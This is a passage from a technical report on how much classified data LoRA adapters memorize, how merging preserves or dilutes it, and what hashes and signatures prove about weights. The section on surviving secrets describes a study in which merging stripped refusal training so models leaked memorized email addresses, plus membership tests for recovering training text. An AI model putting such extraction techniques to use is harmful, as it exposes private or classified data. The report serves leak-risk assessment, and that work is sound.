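An adapter can still store far less than a full model, and only part of a large training set. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The adapter's 80 million bits are about 0.6% of that. At 1 bit per character, the adapter could hold about 13% of Sandia's first contribution to the federated training project, which was about 150 million tokens, or roughly 600 million characters at four characters per token.

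All these capacity figures come from training designed to fill the adapter. The main rank-16 run on the small model went through each random sequence about 32,000 times. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through its data a few times to teach a task.

### What supervised fine-tuning stores

Tan and colleagues also tested more ordinary training. They added a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters to an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained it on 2,000 questions, going through the set three times. Most questions asked the model to read one field from a made-up personnel record included in the question. They also planted secrets, questions whose answers appeared only as training targets. One asked for the code of "user80400", and the answer was 49.

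Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token, stored 92% of the bits of the two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits of the eight-digit ones. The 60% is an average, and the amount stored depended strongly on how often a secret appeared in the training set. An eight-digit secret carries 26.4 bits. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a secret that appeared once, giving the model roughly a 1 in 4 million chance of producing the number. It stored 18.9 bits after four appearances, for a chance of about 1 in 180, and 23.8 bits after sixteen, for a chance of about 1 in 6.

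The adapter stored some secrets poorly because the training data repeated them too few times, not because the adapter lacked space. All 36 eight-digit secrets carried about 950 bits in total, while an adapter of this size could hold about 4.4 million at 2 bits per parameter. In a collection of weapons reports, a basic fact about a design may recur in hundreds of documents, so the facts that matter most may also be the ones an adapter stores best. But the experiment used one small model and artificial secrets, and a larger model could need a quite different number of repetitions.

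An adapter can store much of a text without being able to recite it. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters to memorize long passages and found cases where the average prediction error was close to zero but the model got almost none of the passage right. One badly predicted token was enough to throw off everything after it. So a reviewer who asks an adapter to recite a classified report and gets nonsense after the first line has learned little about how much of the report the adapter stores.

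### What reinforcement learning stores

Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model wrote eight answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. The model saw the correct answer only if it happened to produce it.

GRPO stored none of the bits of any planted secret, though this result depends partly on the measure, which counts only what the model gains beyond a uniform guess among the possible codes. The model never guessed an eight-digit secret. It made 1,536 attempts at each two-digit secret that appeared 64 times, and between 0 and 10 of them were right. The code for the secret it guessed right ten times became 0.48 bits shorter, but the measure didn't count this because the model still did no better than a uniform guess.

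This is an advantage over supervised fine-tuning, but it does not make reinforcement learning on classified data safe in general. GRPO failed to store the secrets because they were random numbers the model could not guess, and quantities in physics are not random. Suppose a classified answer key gives the value of some design parameter, and a capable model considers ten values plausible. It will try the right one about one time in ten, and every reward makes that value more likely. By the end of training it may give the classified value with confidence without having seen the document. Singling out one of ten equally likely values takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The researchers found a harmless version of this in three-digit addition, where the model was usually right from the start. GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples in that task, compared with 193 for supervised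 fine-tuning.

The scoring rule also matters. The experiment gave a reward only when an answer began with the exact target. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) also started with an exact-match reward, but switched to partial credit for overlapping tokens because exact matching gave no training signal. A laboratory might do the same for the same reason, and a model could then work out a long secret piece by piece.

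Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues more generally that reinforcement learning takes in little information, because a score that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit. But the limit grows with the number of answers. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 answers to each could take in up to 320,000 bits, enough for about 12,000 eight-digit numbers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million scored answers, could have taken in up to 5.3 million bits.

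Training questions can leak too, and a question about a weapon can contain classified details even if its answer is a single number. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning, only the opening of its chat format and collected 100,000 outputs. Some repeated training questions word for word. The model's probability of producing certain questions had also risen from about 10⁻¹¹ before reinforcement learning to 10⁻⁵ after it, and the researchers could not explain why. This was a full model trained with a different algorithm, so an adapter trained with GRPO might behave differently.

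### Rank and knowledge capacity

Developers most often control an adapter's size by setting its rank. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 for two 8-billion-weight models, using either a phone book of fictional people or a set of false statements that contradicted what the model had already learned. Higher-rank adapters could store more. At any fixed rank, recall dropped once the dataset grew past a certain size, and that size was smaller at low ranks. Adapters on MLP layers again did better than adapters on attention layers.

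Back and colleagues found that the knowledge stored per parameter peaked at a low rank, around 4, while Tan and colleagues found that it kept rising up to rank 16. The most likely explanation is training time. Back and colleagues stopped after 1,500 steps of eight examples each, which may be too few to fill a large adapter. They also counted only material that a model could recall above a set accuracy, so partly stored facts contributed nothing. The longer runs are the better guide to accidental release, because a cautious laboratory should assume that its training was effective.

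How much an adapter stores also depends on how developers prepare the data. When Back and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on the introductions of recent scientific papers, the Llama model scored 3.2 out of 10 on questions about them. When they trained on question-and-answer pairs instead, 40 of which another model had written from each introduction, the score rose to 5.9. Developers often convert documents this way to improve fine-tuning, and a laboratory that did so with classified reports would probably store more of their content in an adapter of the same size.

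### Size as a safety threshold

The evidence is against setting a rank or file size below which a laboratory could exempt adapters of normal size from classified handling. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, at rank 1, has about 3 million parameters and could hold 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The constants in a formula with three of them, each given to four digits, need about 40 bits. Lowering the rank reduces how many documents an adapter can hold, but does little to prevent it from storing a particular fact that the training data repeat.

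Adapters of the same rank can differ in both number of parameters and recall. The 17-megabyte and 80-megabyte adapters above are both rank 16, but the larger one has more parameters, mainly because it adapts all the linear layers. In a phone-book test by Xu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B recalled 38% of the numbers exactly after ordinary fine-tuning at rank 16, and Qwen3-8B recalled 85%. A training method that concentrates on poorly learned tokens raised the Llama figure to 71% without increasing the adapter's size.

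File size is also a poor guide to capacity, because it depends on how precisely the software stores each number. Going from 16 to 32 bits per weight doubles the file, but in the 2025 measurements on full models it raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

A threshold could in principle be set far lower. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used GRPO to train an adapter of 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, and raised a Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. That is 208 bits of storage, too few for a page of text but enough for several eight-digit numbers. The adapter presumably improved the model's answers this much by drawing on abilities the base model already had. If the base model had been trained on classified data, an adapter too small to contain a secret might still make the model more likely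 to reveal one.

An adapter's classification therefore has to follow from its training data and base model, regardless of its size. Size is more useful after an accidental release, when investigators need an upper limit on how much information got out. An 80-megabyte adapter cannot contain all of an archive that compresses to 250 megabytes, but it could contain the archive's most sensitive reports.

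## What merging carries from an adapter into a larger model

Merging an adapter into a larger model copies at least some of what the adapter stored, but how easily it can be extracted depends on the merge. If someone adds one adapter to its own base model at full strength, the merged model behaves almost exactly as the two did together. If the adapter is added at reduced strength alongside several others, the merged model usually stops reciting the stored text. Statistical tests can still detect traces of that text, and researchers recovered whole secrets in one set of experiments.

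### The arithmetic of merging

The models that go into a merge are its parents. If they all started from a base model with weights θ₀, and parent *i* has weights θᵢ, the parent's task vector is the difference

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

For a low-rank adapter, the task vector is (a/r)BA in each matrix that the adapter changes and zero everywhere else, as Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, point out. Developers can therefore merge adapters with the same methods they use for fully fine-tuned models. Four are common:

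- Plain averaging takes the mean of the parents' weights. With N parents, the result is θ₀ + (1/N)(τ₁ + … + τ_N), so each task vector has a merging coefficient of 1/N.
- Task arithmetic adds the task vectors with coefficients that the developer chooses: θ₀ + c₁τ₁ + … + c_Nτ_N. Developers often use one coefficient for all the parents and tune it on test questions. The coefficients don't have to add up to 1.
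- TIES sets the smallest entries in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then works out whether the parents' changes are mostly positive or mostly negative, and averages only the changes with the winning sign.
- DARE sets a random fraction p of each task vector's entries to zero, multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), and combines the results as in task arithmetic.

TIES and DARE can discard most of the numbers in an adapter, but this does not necessarily remove most of the classified information it holds. DARE at p = 0.9, for example, sets nine in ten entries to zero and multiplies the rest by ten. Because an adapter's effect on an answer is a sum over very many entries, the effect stays about the same on average.

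TIES can make an adapter's contribution stronger than plain averaging would. If three parents change a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, plain averaging gives +0.2, while TIES drops the negative change and averages the other two to give +0.4. If only one parent's change to a weight is large enough to survive pruning, TIES keeps that change at full size. A classified adapter that altered weights the other parents left alone would therefore affect the merged model more under TIES than under plain averaging.

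Horoi and colleagues advise against merging the B and A matrices separately. Averaging two B matrices, averaging two A matrices and multiplying the results gives

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two products come from neither training run and tend to make the model worse, but the merged model still contains a quarter of each adapter.

### Folding one adapter into its base model

Folding a single adapter into its base model is a merge with a coefficient of 1. In exact arithmetic, the merged model gives the same answers as the base model with the adapter attached, including any that reveal secrets.

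Merging can lose small changes to rounding, however. Developers often store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits, so a change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight rounds back to the original value. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 adapter checkpoints before and after merging them into bf16 base models, using 3,406 test prompts. The two versions gave the same answer on 92.4% to 99.1% of the prompts. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a merged model only if it agreed on at least 99% of prompts and its headline results moved by no more than two percentage points. Only 3 of the 51 passed. One training method lost some of its effect in the merge, probably because it had made many tiny changes that rounding erased.

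With an agreement rate above 92%, rounding comes nowhere near removing secrets, though that rate is too low for a careful experiment. Rounding has a larger effect at very small coefficients. In the merge at 0.01 described earlier, a bf16 file might keep little of the adapter, while a 32-bit file would keep nearly all of it.

### Why the parents need a common base

Merging software adds or averages the weights in matching positions, so the parents' matrices must have the same shapes. Identical shapes are not enough, because two networks trained separately can do the same job with their internal units in a different order. The weights in a given position then have unrelated functions, and their average is meaningless. Fine-tuned versions of one base model avoid this problem because they share most of their training history. Researchers have found that models on the straight line between the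 weights of two such versions usually work well too, a property called linear mode connectivity.

Many models, including the plain and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, have identical shapes but different weights. A program that checks only shapes will merge an adapter into the wrong model without raising an error. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) proposes checking that every adapter matches the base model and that its task vector is not practically zero. It applied both checks to four public adapters for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, and two failed.

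Merging an adapter into the wrong base may produce a model that answers badly. The merged weights still include the adapter's task vector, and the same subtraction as in the 0.01 merge would recover it. Poor answers are therefore not evidence that the file is safe to share.

### Merging in a commercial model

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes how a company used merging to build a language model with 111 billion weights for business customers. After training a base model, Cohere went through five stages:

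1. It fine-tuned the base model to follow instructions.
2. It made six copies of the result and trained each one further as an "expert" in one area. The areas were code, safety, answering from retrieved documents, mathematics, languages other than English, and long texts.
3. It merged the six experts into one model by weighted averaging.
4. It trained six new experts from that merged model, mainly by rewarding better answers, and merged those as well.
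5. It trained the final merge further to improve its style.

Cohere chose the averaging weights by hand, guided by about 500 measures of performance. It also tried task vectors and a more complicated averaging method, but found no significant improvement. The main advantage of merging was that separate teams could work on their own experts at their own pace and combine the results later. Merging took so little computing that testing the merged models became the bottleneck. Cohere released the final weights for non-commercial research, so anyone can download a model with twelve experts in its ancestry.

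A weapons laboratory might want the same arrangement for the same reason, with one team training on classified reports and the others on open literature. Every model after the first merge, including the six new experts in the next stage, would then descend from the classified expert, even if no later team used classified data.

Repeated merging wouldn't necessarily dilute that expert further. If it had a coefficient of one sixth in the first merge, each of the six new experts would start with that sixth already in its weights. Averaging them would give

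θ_final = θ_merged + w₁τ′₁ + … + w₆τ′₆

where the weights w add up to 1 and each τ′ is one new expert's change from the merged model. The whole of θ_merged is still there, along with the classified expert's sixth.

### A toy example of dilution

The numbers in this example are invented. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If one token leads another by d logits, the model is eᵈ times as likely to choose it. Suppose the next token of a secret trails its best rival by 4 logits in the base model, and a classified adapter at full strength adds 10 to the difference. If the effect is proportional to the merging coefficient c, the secret's lead is

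lead = 10c − 4

| Merging coefficient | Secret's lead in logits | Odds of the secret against its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | −4 | 1 to 55 |
| 1/8 | −2.75 | 1 to 16 |
| 1/4 | −1.5 | 1 to 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | Even |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 403 to 1 |

The secret is the model's top answer whenever c is above 0.4. In a plain average of eight parents, c is 1/8, so a reviewer who looks only at the top answer will see the rival every time. But the odds of the secret are about 3.5 (e^1.25) times their value in the base model. If the model samples between the two tokens according to their probabilities, it will produce the secret about once in 17 tries, compared with once in 56 for the base model.

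As c falls, longer secrets stop appearing in the model's output sooner. If a secret consists of eight tokens like this one, and the model samples each in turn, it produces the whole secret 98% of the time at full strength, 8% of the time at c = 1/2, and about once in 6 billion tries at c = 1/8. Nobody would find it by asking at c = 1/8, but the base model would need about 90 trillion tries, so the merged model is still some 15,000 times as likely to produce the secret. Anyone who already had the text could detect the difference by comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to it.

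Real networks follow the formula only approximately. Each layer applies nonlinear functions to the previous layer's output, so halving a change to the weights does not exactly halve its effect on the logits. The other adapters in the merge also raise or lower the scores of both the secret and its rival. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the proportional rule. In its mathematical model, the lead an adapter gives the right answer on its own training data is, after merging, close to the original lead times the merging coefficient. The possible error grows with the total size of all the coefficients, so the rule is most reliable when the adapters interfere little with one another.

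Experimental evidence also suggests that the base model's initial answers affect what survives merging. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) started with 824 factual questions that a 3-billion-weight Llama model got wrong. For each question, they trained a separate adapter on a relevant encyclopedia article. They kept the 639 adapters that corrected the error, merged each with random sets of the others, and checked whether the merged model still chose the right answer from eight options. Corrections survived more often when the base model's favourite wrong answer had only a small lead. The size of the adapter's weight changes was almost unrelated to whether the correction survived.

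This is worrying for weapons data because a capable base model can often predict a physical quantity approximately, but not a randomly generated access code. A merge could therefore preserve a design parameter while losing a password from the same report.

### Evidence that merging loses memorized text

In an early test, reported in *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned several copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of which were the same for every copy. They trained each copy for ten passes over its articles, then averaged the weights of two, three or four copies.

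Memorization is measured as the original GPT-2's probability for a text divided by the new model's probability. A ratio of 1 means that both models assign the text the same probability, and a lower ratio means that the new model has memorized more.

| Model | Articles that only one parent saw | Articles that every parent saw |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average of two models | 0.48 | 0.23 |
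| Average of three models | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Average of four models | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Averaging more parents weakens the merged model's memory of articles that only one parent was trained on. On a logarithmic scale, where the toy example's rule would apply, averages of two, three and four parents kept about 47%, 28% and 18% of a single model's gain over the original GPT-2. Dilution alone would have left 50%, 33% and 25%, so most of the loss appears to come from dilution, with some from interference.

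Substantial memorization remains after merging. The ratios appear to be averages per token, since they match the models' change in prediction error on unseen text. If so, the average of four models gives each token of a memorized article about 1.3 times the probability that the original GPT-2 gave it. Over a passage of 100 tokens, this makes the exact wording about a trillion times as likely. The model would still almost never recite the passage, but it clearly differs from a model that was never trained on it.

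The articles that every parent model was trained on hardly faded. In federated training, if all three weapons laboratories hold a copy of the same classified report, averaging will not dilute it, because all three sets of weights have moved in a similar direction. *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning* (Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2025) found the same pattern in image classifiers trained to recognise coloured or patterned patches. A merged model kept a cue that both parents had learned and quickly lost one that only a single parent had learned. Merging two successive stages of one training run preserved more than merging two models trained separately, so averaging several checkpoints from a classified run should offer especially little protection.

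Horoi and colleagues studied which training examples a merge loses. They fine-tuned image classifiers on eight tasks and small language models on seven, for between 2 and 2,048 training steps, and merged models trained for the same number of steps. They measured memorization in the image classifiers by training many models with and without particular examples and comparing each model's confidence in the right answer. Training on an easy example made almost no difference to confidence, but training on a hard one raised it by 0.21 after 256 steps and by 0.45 after 2,048, so the models were largely memorizing unusual cases in the later part of training.

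More than half of the examples that a model classified correctly before merging and wrongly afterwards came from the hardest 30%. Hard examples were therefore overrepresented among these new errors, but this does not mean that merging caused errors on most of them. The researchers attribute the pattern to interference, because learning an unusual example requires weight changes that don't help with the other tasks and often conflict with them.

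Longer training reduced the accuracy of merges more for adapters than for fully fine-tuned models. Merges of rank-8 adapters for the image classifiers were most accurate, at 65% to 67%, when the adapters had trained for only 64 to 128 steps. By 2,048 steps the adapters were slightly better at their own tasks, but merges by averaging, task arithmetic and DARE were 5 to 6 points less accurate, and TIES merges were more than 16 points less accurate. The drop was smaller for higher-rank adapters.

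The GPT-2 experiments show a similar effect of training time. In averages of three models, 5, 10 and 20 passes through the articles gave single-model ratios of 0.39, 0.22 and 0.10, but after merging the ratios were 0.68, 0.66 and 0.70. The extra memorization from longer training did not persist after merging. Longer training is still not a useful precaution, because the same model would leak far more if someone used it unmerged.

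*Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) describes the test whose documents most resemble technical reports. The Amazon researchers trained a separate rank-64 adapter for each document in several collections, using an 8-billion-weight model. For each question, a search program picked the most relevant documents and averaged their adapters.

| Collection | Base model without documents | One adapter | Average of three adapters |
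|---|---|---|---|
| IBM technical support notes | 21.1 | 57.4 | 23.5 |
| Company earnings reports | 2.9 | 34.5 | 4.9 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers. Averaging three adapters removed nearly all the benefit of training on the documents, and larger adapters didn't help. More elaborate merging methods brought no significant improvement either. One adapter trained on all the documents together scored higher than the three averaged adapters, with 40.0 on the support notes and 13.0 on the earnings reports. A laboratory would probably train its classified adapter on many reports at once, so merging only that adapter into a model would not cause the losses in the table.

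### Evidence that secrets survive

Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) reported a much more alarming result in *Merger-as-a-Stealer*. They trained five open models on pairs of names and email addresses, then trained them to refuse requests for personal data. Before merging, the models gave the exact address in at most 3.5% of cases. After each was merged with a second model, they gave 41.5% to 76% of the addresses drawn from Enron's published emails and 12.5% to 88.5% of a set of invented addresses. With one kind of refusal training, all five models gave almost exactly 76% of the Enron addresses, which suggests that something in the data or the scoring limited the result.

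The second parent was never trained on the addresses, so they must have come from the first. The merge weakened the training that had made the first parent withhold them. A reviewer who had questioned the first parent and received only refusals would have wrongly concluded that it was safe to merge.

The study simulated a deliberate attack with a hostile second parent, so its rates do not estimate how much an innocent merge would leak. But interference between ordinary adapters can also undo learned behaviour. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merging brought back reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer, and attributes this to conflicts between adapters in the network's last layers. An innocent merge could probably weaken a refusal in the same way, though less reliably than a merge designed to do so.

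In the email experiments, how well a secret survived merging depended on what kind of secret it was. With a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the researchers lowered the coefficient from 0.8 to 0.7 for the parent that held the data. Exact recovery of bitcoin addresses, which are long random strings, fell from 33.5% to 2%, while recovery of nine-digit social security numbers barely changed, from 35.5% to 35%. This is what we would expect from the toy example, since every token of a long string has to be right.

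Training text may still be detectable in a merged model that doesn't reproduce it. A membership test tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, for instance by comparing the probabilities two models assign to it. *PermDoRA* (2026) found that ordinary adapter merging was "uniformly vulnerable" to such tests on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The training material included questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

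A membership test needs a candidate text, so it cannot reveal a secret that the tester has not already guessed. But it could help someone who had narrowed a design parameter to a few plausible values, because the merged model might assign a noticeably higher probability to the true one.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the strength of the merges and in what the researchers counted as remembering.

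| Experiment | Number of parents | Coefficient of the parent that learned the data | What counted as remembering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 2, in the main tests | 0.8 | Producing the exact address |
| Zaman and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 1/2 to 1/4 | Giving the training text a higher probability |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | 3, in the figures above | 1/3 | Answering a question correctly |
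| Horoi and colleagues | 7 or 8 | 1/7 or 1/8 for plain averaging, tuned for task arithmetic | Giving the right answer as the top choice |

In the email experiments, most of the first parent went into the merge. The toy secret would also survive at a coefficient of 0.8, with a lead of 4 logits, but would no longer be the top answer at 1/3 or less. The number of parents matters mainly because averaging more of them lowers each coefficient. Task arithmetic doesn't require lowering the coefficients, so someone could add eight adapters at full strength.

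Developers have a reason to use lower coefficients. When Aharon and colleagues merged four public adapters into an 8-billion-weight Llama model without scaling them down, accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points on school mathematics and by 18.3 points on programming. With a coefficient of 0.5, accuracy stayed about the same as the base model's. Many real merges will therefore use intermediate coefficients, at which the merged model could still give some secrets, but not others, as its top answer.

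The best coefficient for the mathematics adapter in that study was −0.5, so the researchers subtracted half of it. In the toy example, subtracting half of the classified adapter would put the secret 9 logits behind, making it less likely than in the base model. The file would still contain the adapter's numbers with their signs reversed, but a reviewer who only questioned the model would find no evidence of them.

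The overlap between the parents' changes matters as much as the coefficients. A second adapter changes a layer's output for input x by (a/r)B₂A₂x. If A₂x is close to zero for the inputs that elicit the secret the first adapter learned, the second adapter barely changes the layer's output for those inputs. If both adapters respond to the same inputs, they can reinforce or cancel each other. Zaman and colleagues found some evidence of this in small text classifiers. The weights that mattered for a task both parents had learned overlapped by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.7 for the weights behind tricks that only one parent had learned.

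Different recall tests can lead to different conclusions about the same merged model. *Mostly Reading* (2026) tested merged document adapters with open-book questions, for which the model can consult the text, and with fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. The open-book scores mostly reflected a general reading skill that all the adapters had learned, so they were a poor guide to whether a merge had kept a particular document's contents. A laboratory that used open-book questions to check a merge for classified content could get a reassuring score that didn't measure whether the model had retained that content.

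The probability tests deserve more weight than the recitation tests in deciding how to handle a merged file. When a merged model fails to recite a secret, the secret may still be its second most likely output, and further training, a different prompt or another merge might make it the most likely again.

### What nobody has measured

No public experiment appears to have tested how well merging preserves specific facts that recur across many technical documents, although much of what a weapons laboratory needs to protect has this form. Existing tests mostly use isolated items, such as an email address, a news article or one support note. A fact that appears in hundreds of reports would probably start with a larger lead, because adapters store repeated facts better, so it might survive at a lower coefficient. But the adapter could also spread the fact over many weight changes that interfere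 with those of the other parents, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

Two studies of merging after much longer training come closest. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) merged models trained on large collections of financial, mathematical or Japanese text. Merging one of these with a general model consistently gave better results than the specialised model alone. *Thomson* (2026) trained models on 20 to 200 billion more tokens of text, then moved the weights partway back towards the earlier model. When the specialised training was strong enough, the merged models, after further training, outperformed a model without specialised training in both the specialist field and general ability.

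Both results show that broad expertise learned from many documents can survive a merge. They don't show whether a particular number or design rule survives, because the tests measured ability in a field and not recall of the training documents. Cohere likewise measured the abilities of Command A, which has 111 billion weights, but did not report how much of any expert's training text remained after merging. The direct tests of memorization used models with at most 14 billion weights. The rates they found could be too high or too low for larger models, which memorize more readily but may also have more room for adapters to merge without interfering with one another.

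It is also unclear how well a merged model can combine secrets from different parents. *Position* (2025), a paper on reusing adapters, argues that adding two adapters together does not let a model answer a question that needs one fact from each. This would limit what the model could work out in a single step, but it would give little protection against a person who asks for the two facts separately and draws the conclusion.

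A laboratory could investigate most of this without using classified data. It could write a set of fictional engineering reports in which some facts appear once and others in ten or a hundred documents, train an adapter on them, and merge it with unrelated adapters at a range of coefficients. For each merge, it could measure exact recall and the probability the merged model assigns to the true facts compared with plausible false ones. Repeating the experiment on models of several sizes would show whether results from small models help predict those from large ones.

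## What hashes and signatures can prove about weights

A hash can show that two files are identical, and a signature can show who vouched for a file. Neither shows what data a model was trained on. Almost any change to a model gives it a new hash, so a laboratory that keeps a list of its classified files' hashes will recognise only exact copies. It is safer to release only files whose full history someone has recorded and approved.

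### Hashes and manifests

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, which software prints as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash.

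To check a file, a program recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the recorded value. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, timed a tool that does this before a program loads a model. The check took 0.03 seconds for a 10-megabyte file and 3.3 seconds for a 1-gigabyte file. At that rate, the 17-megabyte adapter described earlier would take about 0.05 seconds, and its 16-gigabyte base model about 50 seconds.

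Large models seldom come as one file. Developers split the weights into several files, called shards, and store them with a configuration file and a tokenizer (the table that turns text into tokens). Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, recommends shards of about 20 gigabytes, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), so a 130-gigabyte model would need seven. A manifest lists the path and hash of every file. Hashing the manifest itself gives a root hash, one value for the whole model:

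root = H(path₁, H(F₁), …, pathₙ, H(Fₙ))

A program that checks only the listed files will pass a folder that also contains an unlisted one, such as a forgotten intermediate checkpoint. A release check therefore has to refuse any folder with unlisted files. It also has to cover hidden folders such as .git, which can hold earlier versions of the files. Red Hat's example deletes .git before signing, and IBM's instructions for checking its models skip it. Those earlier versions are harmless to a customer checking a download, but a laboratory could publish them by accident.

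### Signing a model and checking it

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025, the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers the whole manifest, so the weights, configuration and tokenizer stand or fall together. Signing takes four steps:

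1. The software hashes every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the paths and hashes into a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and whatever a verifier will need, such as a certificate, in a separate file. The weights stay as they were.

Checking the model goes roughly in reverse. The order below follows *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group.

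1. The verifier looks up whether its organisation trusts this signer.
2. It checks the signature on the manifest.
3. It hashes the files on disk again.
4. It compares each hash with the manifest, and loads the model only if they all match.

In Red Hat's worked example, someone signs a small IBM model and then deletes its configuration file. Verification fails even though the weights are unchanged.

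The check should come before loading because, as Dhekne explains, some file formats can run hidden code as they load. A simpler reason with classified weights is that a server can start answering questions with the wrong adapter as soon as the adapter is loaded.

A thief who steals a long-lived private key could sign anything with it. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces these keys with certificates that last just long enough to sign one model. The signer logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to the signer's identity. A public log records the signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this log lets a company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. A classified network cannot use a public log, and the entries would reveal who was signing models and when. OMS also accepts an organisation's own certificates or a private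 copy of Sigstore, so a laboratory could run the whole process on its classified network.

### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models. As of November 2026, its *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls model signing experimental, and tells users to check version 5.0 and later against an ordinary certificate and version 4.2 and earlier against a Sigstore identity. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a preview in version 1.3.2 of the company's signing product. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has tried a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025).

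These companies mostly want to assure customers that nobody has tampered with a download. A weapons laboratory could use the same software, but it has a different problem, because a classified model remains classified even if nobody has tampered with it.

### Same bytes, same signer, same history

Calling a model "verified" can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence. People often take it to mean that the model's origin is known.

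| Claim | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These are the same bytes | A matching hash | Someone may have recorded the hash of the wrong file |
| This party vouched for them | A valid signature | The signer may be mistaken, or a thief may have the key |
| This is how they were made | A signed record of the inputs and steps | The record may leave out an input |

A hash supports only the first claim. Suppose an unsigned manifest sits in the same folder as the weights it describes. An engineer who copies the wrong folder gets the wrong model and that model's manifest, so every hash matches. Dhekne makes the same point about an attacker who replaces both the weights and the manifest.

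NVIDIA's catalog includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which illustrates the difference between the second claim and the third. The signature is good evidence that NVIDIA published these files, but it is no evidence of what Meta trained the model on.

The time of signing also matters. NVIDIA signs just before publication, and the Kaggle prototype signs during upload, in the uploader's name. If the wrong checkpoint is already in the folder, it will get a valid signature, though that signature would at least identify whom to contact. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and again at publication. The early signature is more useful to a laboratory because the training system still has a record of which files it read.

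A model's signature can still pass verification after a laboratory withdraws its approval of the model. In Dhekne's tests, an earlier model with its own earlier manifest passed because both were authentic. The release software therefore has to check a current list to see whether the model is still approved.

Signing tools do not yet offer much support for the third claim. The 2025 announcement of OMS left support for custom fields to a later version, and Sigstore describes trusted provenance as a future step. Sharif writes in an Internet-Draft that SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for describing what a model came from, have no built-in cryptographic verification.

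### Ordinary changes that break a hash

Some everyday operations change a model's hashes but preserve all or nearly all of its knowledge. The table compares hashing whole files with hashing each tensor (a single matrix or list of weights).

| Operation | File hashes | Tensor hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or renaming a file | Same | Same |
| Resharding (dividing the same weights among files differently) | Change | Same |
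| One more training step on all the weights | Change | Nearly all change |
| Further training with some layers frozen | Change for files with trained layers | Change only in the trained layers |
| Merging in an adapter | Change for files with adapted matrices | Change only in the adapted matrices |
| Converting 16-bit numbers to 32-bit | Change | All change |
| Quantization (rounding the weights to, say, 4 bits) | Change | Nearly all change |

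Converting a model from 16 to 32 bits is the clearest case of hashes failing to match even though the weights are the same. Every weight keeps exactly the same value but takes up four bytes instead of two.

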